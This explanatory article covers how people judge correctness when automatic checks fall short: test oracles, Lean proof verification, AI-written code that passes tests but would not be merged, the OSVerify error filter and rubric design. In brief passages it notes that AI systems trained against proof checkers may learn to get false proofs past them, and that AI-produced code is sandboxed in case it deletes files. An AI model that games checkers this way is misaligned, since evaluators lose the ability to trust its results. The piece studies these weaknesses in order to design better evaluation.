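# Human Judgement of Correctness Where Automatic Checks Fall Short, and How Judges Should Report Confidence

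## Test oracles and the human judge

Human judgement of correctness means having people decide whether work is right when no program or answer key can settle the matter. Referees do this for mathematical proofs, and software maintainers do it for changes that outsiders submit. The practice is old, but the evaluation of AI systems has made it more important. Researchers report how many problems a model solved, and many of those counts depend on a person who read the answers and accepted them. How much should we trust these decisions, and what should judges report about their own chance of error?

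In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines whether a program's output for a given input is correct. It can be another program, a table of correct results or a person. A person who serves as the oracle is a *judge*, though other fields prefer referee, rater, grader or annotator. An AI model in the same role is an *AI judge*.

### The oracle problem

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the first use of the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, quotes Howden's 1981 definition of an oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". His examples included tables, hand-calculated values and informal descriptions of requirements. No machine in 1981 could apply an informal description, so the idea included a human judge almost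 from the start.

Howden assumed that testing requires an oracle, a mechanism for determining whether a program's output is correct. Elaine Weyuker, in "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982), pointed out that often none exists. Her non-testable programs include those written "in order to determine the answer in the first place", which nobody would need if they already knew the right output. Weyuker argued that in practice testers rely on partial knowledge. For example, Kaner notes in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* that few people know offhand what 1.465732 times 2.74312 is, but anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000.

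The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on it, dated 1978 to 2012. Only 56, about 8%, dealt with how to cope when no automatic oracle exists. In that case the final source of information is a person, who may know informal expectations and domain norms that nobody has written into a specification.

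The survey also defines an oracle D as a function that takes a record of a system's inputs and outputs and returns true (acceptable) or false. D is a partial function, so it may return nothing for some records. The ground truth, G, is an ideal oracle that covers every case and always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). Oracles cannot in general be both, and G is unavailable in all but trivial cases. Anyone who wants to measure an oracle's accuracy in other cases therefore has to compare it with another oracle instead of G, often another person.

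### From full checkers to none

Some oracles are full checkers, which can determine whether any output of the kind they cover is correct. The simplest is an exact answer key. A far more powerful one is a proof kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of AI systems on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Every solution was formally verified, so no referee had to vouch for the arguments. Someone still had to check that each formal statement matched the problem mathematicians had in mind, a condition that the Lean reference manual spells out.

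Partial oracles are much more common. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) use the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. If a programmer forgets the exception, the function will still pass on 2023, 2024 and 2000, and the mistake will appear only when someone tries a year such as 1900. Unit tests, which check one small part of a program on chosen inputs, show only whether it handles those inputs correctly.

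Another partial oracle needs no known answer. For every number a, e^a times e^−a equals 1, so a tester can run an exponential program on 0.3 and on −0.3 and multiply the results. Testers call such a rule, which must hold between several outputs of the same program, a *metamorphic relation*. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), a reissue of the 1998 report that introduced the method, stresses that the method does not presuppose an oracle. However, the relation can hold even when nearly every output is wrong. A program that computes 2^a instead of e^a satisfies it. Testers also compare two programs that different teams wrote for the same job, or watch for crashes, which are faults in almost any program.

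None of this helps with a proof in ordinary prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how AI systems did on one set of research problems. After expert review, about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model counted as correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent. A proof kernel either accepts or rejects a formal proof, so a count of the proofs it accepts is exact and doesn't depend on a majority of assessors.

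Mughal and Bilal separate the mechanism that produces an oracle's verdict from the verdict's authority, meaning what one would point to in defending it, because two AI judges can look identical while one relies on a written specification and the other only on what it learned in training. Of the 83 studies of language-model oracles in their review, 35 used oracles whose authority came mainly from a description of intended behaviour, 17 from the existing code or its tests, 17 from the model's own knowledge and 7 from criteria that a person supplied. They rank these sources on conceptual grounds and did not measure error rates. It is also useful to ask what human judges can point to, since a referee who rejects a proof can identify the false step, while a reviewer of professional advice may have little to cite except experience.

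### Why the human is a fallback

*A Survey on Test Oracles* describes human oracles as error-prone, slow and very expensive. In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser measured error rates among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers used documentation to judge whether tool-generated statements about the behaviour of Java programs were right. Those who took no qualification test answered wrongly 62% of the time and recognised only 20% of the wrong statements, fewer than random choice among the four options would have caught. Workers who had passed a short test erred 10% of the time on a simple, well-documented class and 31% of the time on harder cases from public bug reports.

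Answers from qualified workers took much longer to collect. Twenty answers per task from unqualified workers arrived within a median of 4 hours, while five from qualified workers took 4 days and fifteen took 26 days. Money was the smallest problem, at 15 to 20 cents per completed task, though that rate is too low for refereeing a research proof.

Human judges are useful even where an automatic check exists, because they bring expectations that nobody wrote down. Kaner, following an argument that Doug Hoffman made in 1998, imagines a program that adds 2 and 2, prints 4 and takes ten hours to do it. An automatic comparison with the expected result would pass this program, but a person at the keyboard would not. Similarly, if a test expects a network printer to produce a page within a minute, and another user's long document is ahead in the queue, the script reports a failure, but a person would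 see that the printer is working. But judges can disagree about these unwritten expectations.

### Verdicts, errors and confidence

A judge's decision, or *verdict*, is pass, fail or inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict can be correct. For example, the crowd workers could answer that the documentation did not contain enough information, and this was the correct answer for one of the hard statements.

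The ten-hour sum is a *false pass*, an incorrect output that the oracle accepts. The printer is a *false fail*, a correct output that the oracle rejects. Kaner calls them the miss and the false alarm. A sound oracle, in the sense above, never gives a false pass, and a complete one never gives a false fail. Human judges give both, in proportions that depend on the material. The qualified workers accepted 14% of the wrong statements in the simple cases and 22% in the hard ones. Of the statements they rejected, 11% were correct in the simple cases and 43% in the hard ones. Pastore and colleagues infer that workers in doubt prefer to reject. This caution does little harm in a search for bugs but a good deal when the aim is to credit correct work.

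The effect of a judge's error rate depends on the *base rate*, the share of outputs that are correct. Myers and Asher (2026), in an exchange on the Lean community's chat, discuss a project in which people graded AI solutions to Erdős problems. The graders found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, so by their grading the base rate was 63 in 200, or about 32%. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects one in ten correct solutions and wrongly passes one in ten flawed ones. The judge then passes about 57 correct solutions and about 14 flawed ones, so roughly one pass in five is false. If only 20 of the 200 were correct, the same judge would pass 18 correct solutions and 18 flawed ones, so half of the passes would be false.

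A *rubric* is a set of written criteria for what the judge should look for and how the findings determine a verdict. A rubric for a prose proof might require that the argument prove the statement as posed and that every step follow from earlier ones or from a known result. It might also fail any proof with a gap the author cannot repair. The last rule matters because two referees can find the same gap and disagree about whether the proof should fail. If they still disagree, *adjudication* turns their conflicting verdicts into one, for instance by bringing in a third referee.

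*Confidence* is the probability a judge gives that the verdict is right. A referee who passes proofs at 80% confidence expects one such verdict in five to be wrong. Barr and colleagues define a *probabilistic oracle*, which also returns a number between 0 and 1, but that number describes the output rather than the verdict. The two are easy to confuse, but a judge who fails an output at 80% confidence gives it only a 20% probability of being correct.

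*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and results. If a judge gives 50 verdicts at 80% confidence and about 40 prove right, the match is good. A *proper scoring rule* scores these statements so that judges expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. A judge who privately thinks 60% gains nothing by writing 90%. Both require some cases where the correct answer is known. Organisers can get these by mixing in *seeded items*, outputs whose correctness they already know, to test the judges. Similarly, the researchers in the crowd study planted faults in Java's Stack class, so they knew which statements about it were wrong.

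### Agreement without correctness

*Reliability* is how consistently judges reach the same verdict on the same output. *Validity* is how far their verdicts match what is in fact correct. Artstein (2012) uses the example of a thermometer, which can give steady readings and still be wrong if its scale is off. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because if judges are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data. Reliability does not guarantee validity, however, since two observers may share a prejudice. For example, if two referees learned the same false lemma from the same textbook and both pass ten proofs that depend on it, they agree on every proof but are wrong about all ten.

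In the crowd study, at least 18 of the 20 qualified workers chose the same wrong answer on one of the seven hard statements. The researchers blame poor documentation for much of the difficulty of the hard cases. One description of a Java class, for example, led workers to expect a capacity of 174 where 3 was correct. Asking twenty more people to read the same misleading sentence would not have helped. Barr and colleagues observe that an oracle clearly more accurate than a coin toss can give any desired degree of certainty if it is consulted often enough, but this applies only when errors vary at random from one consultation to the next, and errors caused by the same misleading sentence do not.

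### Correct or preferred

Many human evaluations of AI do not include a judgement of correctness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes a common setup in which an evaluator sees two responses to the same prompt, one from model A and one from model B, and either picks the one they prefer or declares a tie. After ties are discarded, the quantity of interest is p, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers B. Because p measures only preference, a response can win even when both are wrong.

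Barr and colleagues allow that one could philosophically regard human oracles as sound and complete, which would make correctness a subjective assessment. This is close to the truth for preferences, because a user who reports liking one website better can hardly be mistaken about it. It fails for proofs, which can be invalid even when a judge accepts them. Problems arise when preferences are used to measure correctness. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 comparisons in which users tried two AI-built websites for one to ten minutes and voted for their favourite. Using these votes as ground truth is reasonable for predicting what users like, but a shop page that adds up the bill wrongly could win such a vote if nobody checked the total.

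*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares annotators' preferences between pairs of answers with correctness scores from an AI judge. The annotators had no preference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 41 times (72%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 82%). The sample is small, and the AI judge is another oracle that can be wrong. If its scores are correct, the annotators preferred the less correct answer in more than a quarter of those 57 comparisons.

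The same people can rank the same pair of answers differently when the question changes. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real ones from an online platform. They judged the plain AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred them in 60.4%. Neither question was about correctness, and putting both on one screen may have influenced the replies, but inferring one judgement from the other would clearly have been a mistake.

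Designers can build correctness into a comparison. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit in which annotators saw a reference answer beside two anonymous responses and had to put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency and formatting only when the responses were otherwise equal. Besides A, B and a tie, they could choose "both bad / cannot judge", which a plain preference vote lacks and which covers cases where neither answer should pass.

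## What automatic checks leave for people to decide

Even when a proof kernel checks a proof, someone has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Software tests leave more for people to decide, because a project's maintainers may reject a change that passes every test. No reliable automatic check exists for proofs in ordinary prose, and AI systems now write them faster than experts can read them.

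### Four questions about a computer-checked proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a sensible precaution, since an AI system trained to get proofs past a checker may learn to get false ones past it too.

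Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, sets out the necessary checks in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog he runs. The occasion was OpenAI's release, a month earlier, of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard argues that four questions need answers before anyone can say that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

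1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, rather than some other?
4. Is the proof valid?

The first question needs human judgement. Buzzard illustrates this with a few lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They state that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is different from c^n. But Lean treats 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a false statement can be well formed. This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove than the original. If someone accidentally limited n to multiples of 4, Fermat's argument for n = 4 would be enough to prove the statement, and Lean would accept this valid proof of the wrong theorem.

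Computers can do most of the work on the other three, though they sometimes need a lot of computing power. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files, and his machine soon ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

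For the third question, people use a program such as comparator, which compares a short file containing only the intended statement with the theorem that the library proves. The fourth question arises because a kernel is software. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let the kernel accept a false proof. The usual remedy is to check the same proof with several independently written kernels.

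### When the statement comes before the proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. He had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note instead of a paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria.

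The checks on the last three were thorough. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. Dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two of the checkers they used have formal soundness proofs, which take set theory for granted and show that the checker will never accept an invalid argument.

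The first question took almost no time because other people had already answered it. Alpöge proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library, whose definitions human experts check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that formal statement sixteen months before the proof appeared.

The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's definition gives it a value there that nobody deliberately chose. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts how Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis depended on this value. If it had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero where the hypothesis allows none, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime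 numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement explicitly excludes s = 1.

Fukui concludes that the people who wrote and vetted this definition were in effect the proof's referees. They did their work before the proof existed, so they could not have tailored the definition to it. He adds that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the proof's author chose it. Readers can also test a statement by its consequences. Sutherland used separately formalised results to connect the theorem with arithmetic inequalities that do not involve zeros, so a reader who distrusts the definition of the zeta function can inspect those inequalities instead.

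### When the statement arrives with the proof

Few theorems already have a vetted formal statement. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions. Anyone judging a proof of that statement has to read those lines first.

In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days under human direction. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. Buzzard estimated that around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which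 fit no general family. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not expose a definition so loose that it covered far too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. A person has to rule this out by reading the definitions.

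In a simpler kind of failure, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard reports that this is true of around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code. One example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalisations were complete. Still, anyone who counted a paper as verified because its Lean code compiled would have been wrong about roughly one in eight. Those main theorems may still be true, but Lean had not checked them.

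A formal theorem can also include an assumption that the informal one lacks. Fukui wrote a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. When he formalised it in Lean, he had to state a claim that the manuscript had skipped. The manuscript relied on certain polynomials not being squares, but such polynomials can still take square values. For example, t² + 1 equals 1 when t is 0. Lean verified that the theorem follows from the missing claim, but not the claim itself. The code compiles, so a reader who overlooked the extra hypothesis would think the problem was solved.

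The most careful published check of a new formal statement concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave a Lean proof that the theory exists to a committee of five experts led by physicist David Gross. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced the committee's formation. In early November, the committee was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account.

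*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The expert committee therefore wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on, an omission that no proof-checking kernel could have detected.

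So the committee's first finding was close to a false pass, because the proof was valid but proved less than the claim. The experts' solution is worth copying. They listed further properties that the real theory must have and asked for proofs of those, instead of arguing about whether the original statement was good enough. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records a less settled case. OpenAI's September 2026 result on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

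### Code that passes its tests

In mathematics, the gap between what is checked and what is claimed usually lies in one statement, but in software it can lie anywhere in the change. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured this gap in software twice. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), its researchers gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. The researchers then reviewed its work by hand and found none of it ready to merge into the project. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. They estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a passing change, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

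The second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects that uses hidden tests to check each fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have refused roughly half of those that passed the tests. METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers are therefore noisy judges, or their standards have changed, and METR adjusted its estimate to allow for this. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally do. They also date from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be different for current models.

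Tests can also fail good code. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one implementation. One set called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because flawed tests made a problem more likely to be picked for the audit. But even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be defective. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped using the benchmark to track progress.

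Newer benchmarks try to grade what maintainers want. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades an AI-written change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. This score is more useful to a maintainer than a pass rate on hidden tests if the grading matches what maintainers would really decide. METR's 68% suggests that this is hard to establish.

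### Filtering before the experts read

If a maintainer can merge half of the changes she reviews, she reads two for each one she merges. In research mathematics, the ratio can be far worse, and each review takes much longer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies how an AI judge can filter the work before people review it.

Accuracy is a poor target for such a filter. If one solution in twenty is correct, a filter that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. Nie and colleagues instead cap the false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct solutions that the filter rejects, and then try to maximize the true negative rate (TNR), the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. The FNR is the filter's rate of false fails, and 1 − TNR is its rate of false passes.

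OSVerify first looks for as many possible errors as it can. An AI model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again unless it is too small to divide. This gives up to seven pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. The model checks each piece with the problem and the complete solution in its input. For each error it finds, it lists the faulty passage and the reason the error would make the argument fail. It is instructed to ignore typos and routine algebra, and to report a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on that step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods.

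This search produces many false alarms, so a second stage checks each proposed error separately. The validator, normally the same model with different instructions, receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It classifies the error as not real, real but minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. OSVerify runs the validator 16 times per error and records the share of "substantial" answers. The solution's score is the highest share among its proposed errors, because one substantial error invalidates the solution. OSVerify rejects solutions whose scores reach a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a human expert.

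The two stages are based on the idea that checking a specific proposed error is easier than finding one. On research-level proofs, the researchers compared how well one model ranked whole solutions with how well it ranked individual proposed errors, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors. This supports the idea, but the comparison is not quite fair, because people labelled the solutions and a stronger AI model labelled the proposed errors.

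### The number of reviews per correct solution

The expert's workload follows from the two rates and the base rate, p. Of all the solutions that enter the filter, a share p is correct, and of these a share 1 − FNR gets through. The correct solutions that reach the expert are therefore p(1 − FNR) of the total. The rest, 1 − p, are incorrect, and a share 1 − TNR of these gets through, so the false passes are (1 − p)(1 − TNR) of the total. The expert has to read both groups. Dividing everything that the expert reads by the correct part gives

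reviews per correct solution = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the correct solution itself, and the fraction is the number of false passes that the expert reads along with it.

Suppose that p, the share of solutions that are correct, is 0.05. Without a filter, TNR and FNR are both 0, and the formula gives 1 + 0.95/0.05, or 20 reviews per correct solution found. With a TNR of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.05, it gives 1 + (0.95 × 0.4)/(0.05 × 0.95), or 9. If there are 2,000 solutions and 100 are correct, the filter passes 95 correct and 760 incorrect ones, so experts review 855. The filter saves them 1,145 reviews but rejects five correct solutions.

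The saving depends heavily on the base rate. If p is 0.32, as in the graded set of Erdős solutions above, the same filter only cuts reviews per correct solution found from about 3.1 to 1.9, which may not be worth even a small loss of correct work. If only one solution in 200 is correct, it cuts them from 200 to about 85. Experts would welcome that, but they would still spend nearly all their time on wrong proofs.

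### How well the filter worked

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition, Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval has 94 solutions to the research problems of the First Proof project. They used fairly weak models to imitate the case where a problem is beyond a model's own ability. The main baseline was voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the score is the share of "reject" votes.

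The table gives the share of incorrect solutions rejected by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, when the filter could reject at most 5% of correct ones. The trained version uses a validator that the researchers trained further on examples of substantial and insubstantial errors. The numbers in brackets come from the formula above, with a base rate of 0.05 and an FNR of 0.05.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
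|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% (13.3 reviews) | 70.4% (6.9) | 89.6% (3.1) |
| Hard2Verify | 69.2% (7.2) | 84.7% (4.1) | 83.2% (4.4) |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% (13.8) | 58.0% (9.4) | 62.3% (8.5) |

On average across the three sets, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer incorrect solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer when it used the trained validator. Extra votes did not close the gap. When the researchers raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, voting rejected 39.7% of the incorrect solutions on Putnam100, down from 41.4%.

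FirstProof-Eval is the best guide to how a filter would perform in research, and the gains there are the smallest. The Putnam100 figures probably overstate how well the filters work. All of its correct solutions are official and all of its incorrect ones were written by AI models, so a filter could do well partly by telling the two styles apart. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the result.

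They ran one test closer to real use. They used 100 other correct Putnam solutions to set a threshold strict enough to give 90% confidence that the false-fail rate would stay below 5% on similar material. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 incorrect solutions in Putnam100 and 2 of the 50 correct ones, a false-fail rate of 4%. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. Voting under the same rule rejected nothing, because even a unanimous vote against a solution was not strong enough evidence.

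The labels came partly from people, and some were wrong. Experts originally marked 42 of the Hard2Verify solutions as correct, but the researchers re-examined them and moved five, about one in eight, to the incorrect group. One of the five, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, assumed that every internal cut runs all the way across. The assumption fails when one wide rectangle sits on top of two narrow ones, because the cut between the narrow ones stops at the wide one.

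The team also ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after revision, so a judge who fails papers only for irreparable errors would still have passed all 11. In another paper, on the Manin constant conjecture in number theory, OSVerify found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. These cases show that the tool can find errors that matter to authors, but not how often it would reject a sound paper, since all 11 preprints contained mistakes.

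### What a false fail costs

The formula counts reviews per correct solution that passes the filter, so it leaves out the correct solutions that the filter rejects. Suppose a filter rejected 99% of incorrect solutions but also half of the correct ones. Of the 2,000 solutions in the example above, it would pass 50 correct and 19 incorrect ones, and experts would need only 1.4 reviews per correct solution. That is far better than OSVerify by this measure, even though the filter would have rejected 50 correct solutions. This is why Nie and colleagues cap the FNR separately instead of only minimising the number of reviews.

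An expert who reviews a false pass loses some time but can reject it, whereas a false fail never reaches an expert, so nobody learns that a correct proof existed. Spot checks of the rejected solutions are of limited help. In the example with 9 reviews, only five of the 1,145 rejected solutions are correct, or one in 229, so a team could read a hundred of them and probably find no correct ones. The team can check for false fails with less work by running solutions already known to be correct through the filter and counting how many it rejects. However, known solutions tend to use familiar methods, and a filter may be more likely to reject a correct argument that is unfamiliar, which is the kind that a real discovery is more likely to contain.

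False fails lower benchmark scores. If a filter rejects 5% of correct proofs, a system that solves 100 problems gets credit for about 95. This hardly matters if the rate is the same for every AI system. But if the filter rejects 2% of one system's correct proofs and 10% of another's, because the second system writes more tersely, it can reverse their ranking.

A stricter cap on false fails means people must review more solutions. On FirstProof-Eval, when the researchers allowed no false fails at all, the untrained OSVerify rejected 50.4% of the incorrect solutions instead of 58.0%. At a base rate of 0.05, that means about 10.4 reviews per correct solution instead of 9.4. The extra review seems worthwhile if the filter loses no correct solutions, but the set contains only 35 of them, and a filter that keeps all 35 could still have a true false-fail rate of around 8%.

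## Turning a rubric into a verdict

A good rubric settles, before anyone starts judging, what counts as a flaw and which flaws are fatal.

### The parts of a rubric

*Criteria* are the things the judge checks, such as whether a proof covers every case. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A binary criterion has two possible answers, an ordinal one has ordered levels, and a nominal one has unordered categories, such as the type of error in a solution. The paper's software also lets an AI judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion because the output contains too little information. The rubric should specify how to handle such a criterion. Scoring it zero treats missing evidence as failure, while dropping it bases the score on the remaining criteria.

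*Anchors* are sample answers that show what each level looks like. Many rubrics only describe the levels in words. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded university-level proofs on a scale of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with sound logic that omits an edge case gets 0.9, one with a small mistake that does not spread to later steps gets 0.75, and one that proves a different statement gets 0. Experts could still disagree about whether an omitted case is an oversight or an error, and a sample proof at each level would help them decide. Rao and Callison-Burch tested such samples on an AI judge that checked students' chemistry answers. Five graded examples raised its accuracy only from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. They improved 54 decisions but made 32 worse.

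*Weights* set how much each criterion counts. In Rao and Callison-Burch's formula, v is 1 if the criterion applies to the output and 0 if it does not, w is its weight, and

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights).

A negative weight penalizes a fault, and the score cannot fall below 0. Suppose three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, and an invented citation has weight −4. An answer that meets the first two criteria but contains an invented citation scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40%.

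The last part is the rule that turns the findings into a verdict. The simplest is a threshold, such as passing everything that scores at least 70%. Some benchmarks report only the score and leave readers to decide what counts as a pass.

### One judgement or many

The QEDBench scale is *holistic*, meaning the judge reads the whole proof and gives one overall score. With an *analytic* rubric, the judge scores each criterion separately. Separate scores make the judgement easier to check, because a colleague who doubts one finding can look at that criterion alone. Organisers can also see which criteria cause most of the disagreement. Separate scores may also limit the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality, such as fluent writing, raises the marks for others. However, a holistic judge needs less time and can consider how the parts fit together.

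An analytic rubric can have yes-or-no criteria or finer scales. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, reports that yes-or-no criteria produce more agreement. This is partly because coarse labels discard information. Two referees who would give a proof 6 and 9 out of 10 disagree on that scale, but both may pass it if the only choices are pass and fail.

Judges also need to know who the work is written for. Gonzalez and colleagues prepared two rubrics for each problem, one for a university course and one for specialists. Under the course rubric for a problem about paths in a graph, a proof loses marks if it assumes that a constant α is below 1/2 without deriving this from the hypothesis. The specialist rubric has no such penalty at the same level, because it allows steps that are trivial to an expert. Two judges who assume different readers can therefore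 disagree about a proof they both understand.

### Points and gates

Suppose a rubric gives 2 points for setting up a proof, 3 for reducing the theorem to a key lemma, 2 for proving the lemma and 3 for deriving the theorem from it. A proof that does everything except prove the lemma earns 8 of the 10 points, but it doesn't prove the theorem, because the lemma may be false. A *gate* is a rule that fails the whole output for one fatal error, however many points the rest would earn.

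The choice between giving partial credit and requiring every part to be right makes a large difference. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored AI answers to 63 multi-part problems that ask for derivations of published physics results. It reported both the average share of parts each model got right and the share of problems with every part right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88% by the first measure and 68% by the second. Of the 133 incomplete answers from five models, 78 missed just one part.

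The two measures can rank models differently. Qwen3.7-Max scored higher than GLM-5.2 on parts, by 84.3% to 82.3%, but GLM solved 34 problems completely and Qwen solved 33. On a second set of 43 problems, access to tools raised GLM's score on parts from 59% to 69%, while its number of complete solutions fell from 14 to 13. Most of the rise came from problems that GLM had left unanswered without tools. A missed part does not always invalidate the rest of a solution as a false lemma would, because some parts cover separate consequences of the same theory, so the whole-problem score measures completeness as well as validity.

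Gates also magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose an output must meet all 20 criteria in a rubric, and the judge wrongly marks a met criterion as failed 1% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, a perfect output passes with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. With summed points and equal weights, the same output would score 99% on average. It therefore makes sense to gate only the few criteria whose failure makes the output wrong, and to give points for the rest.

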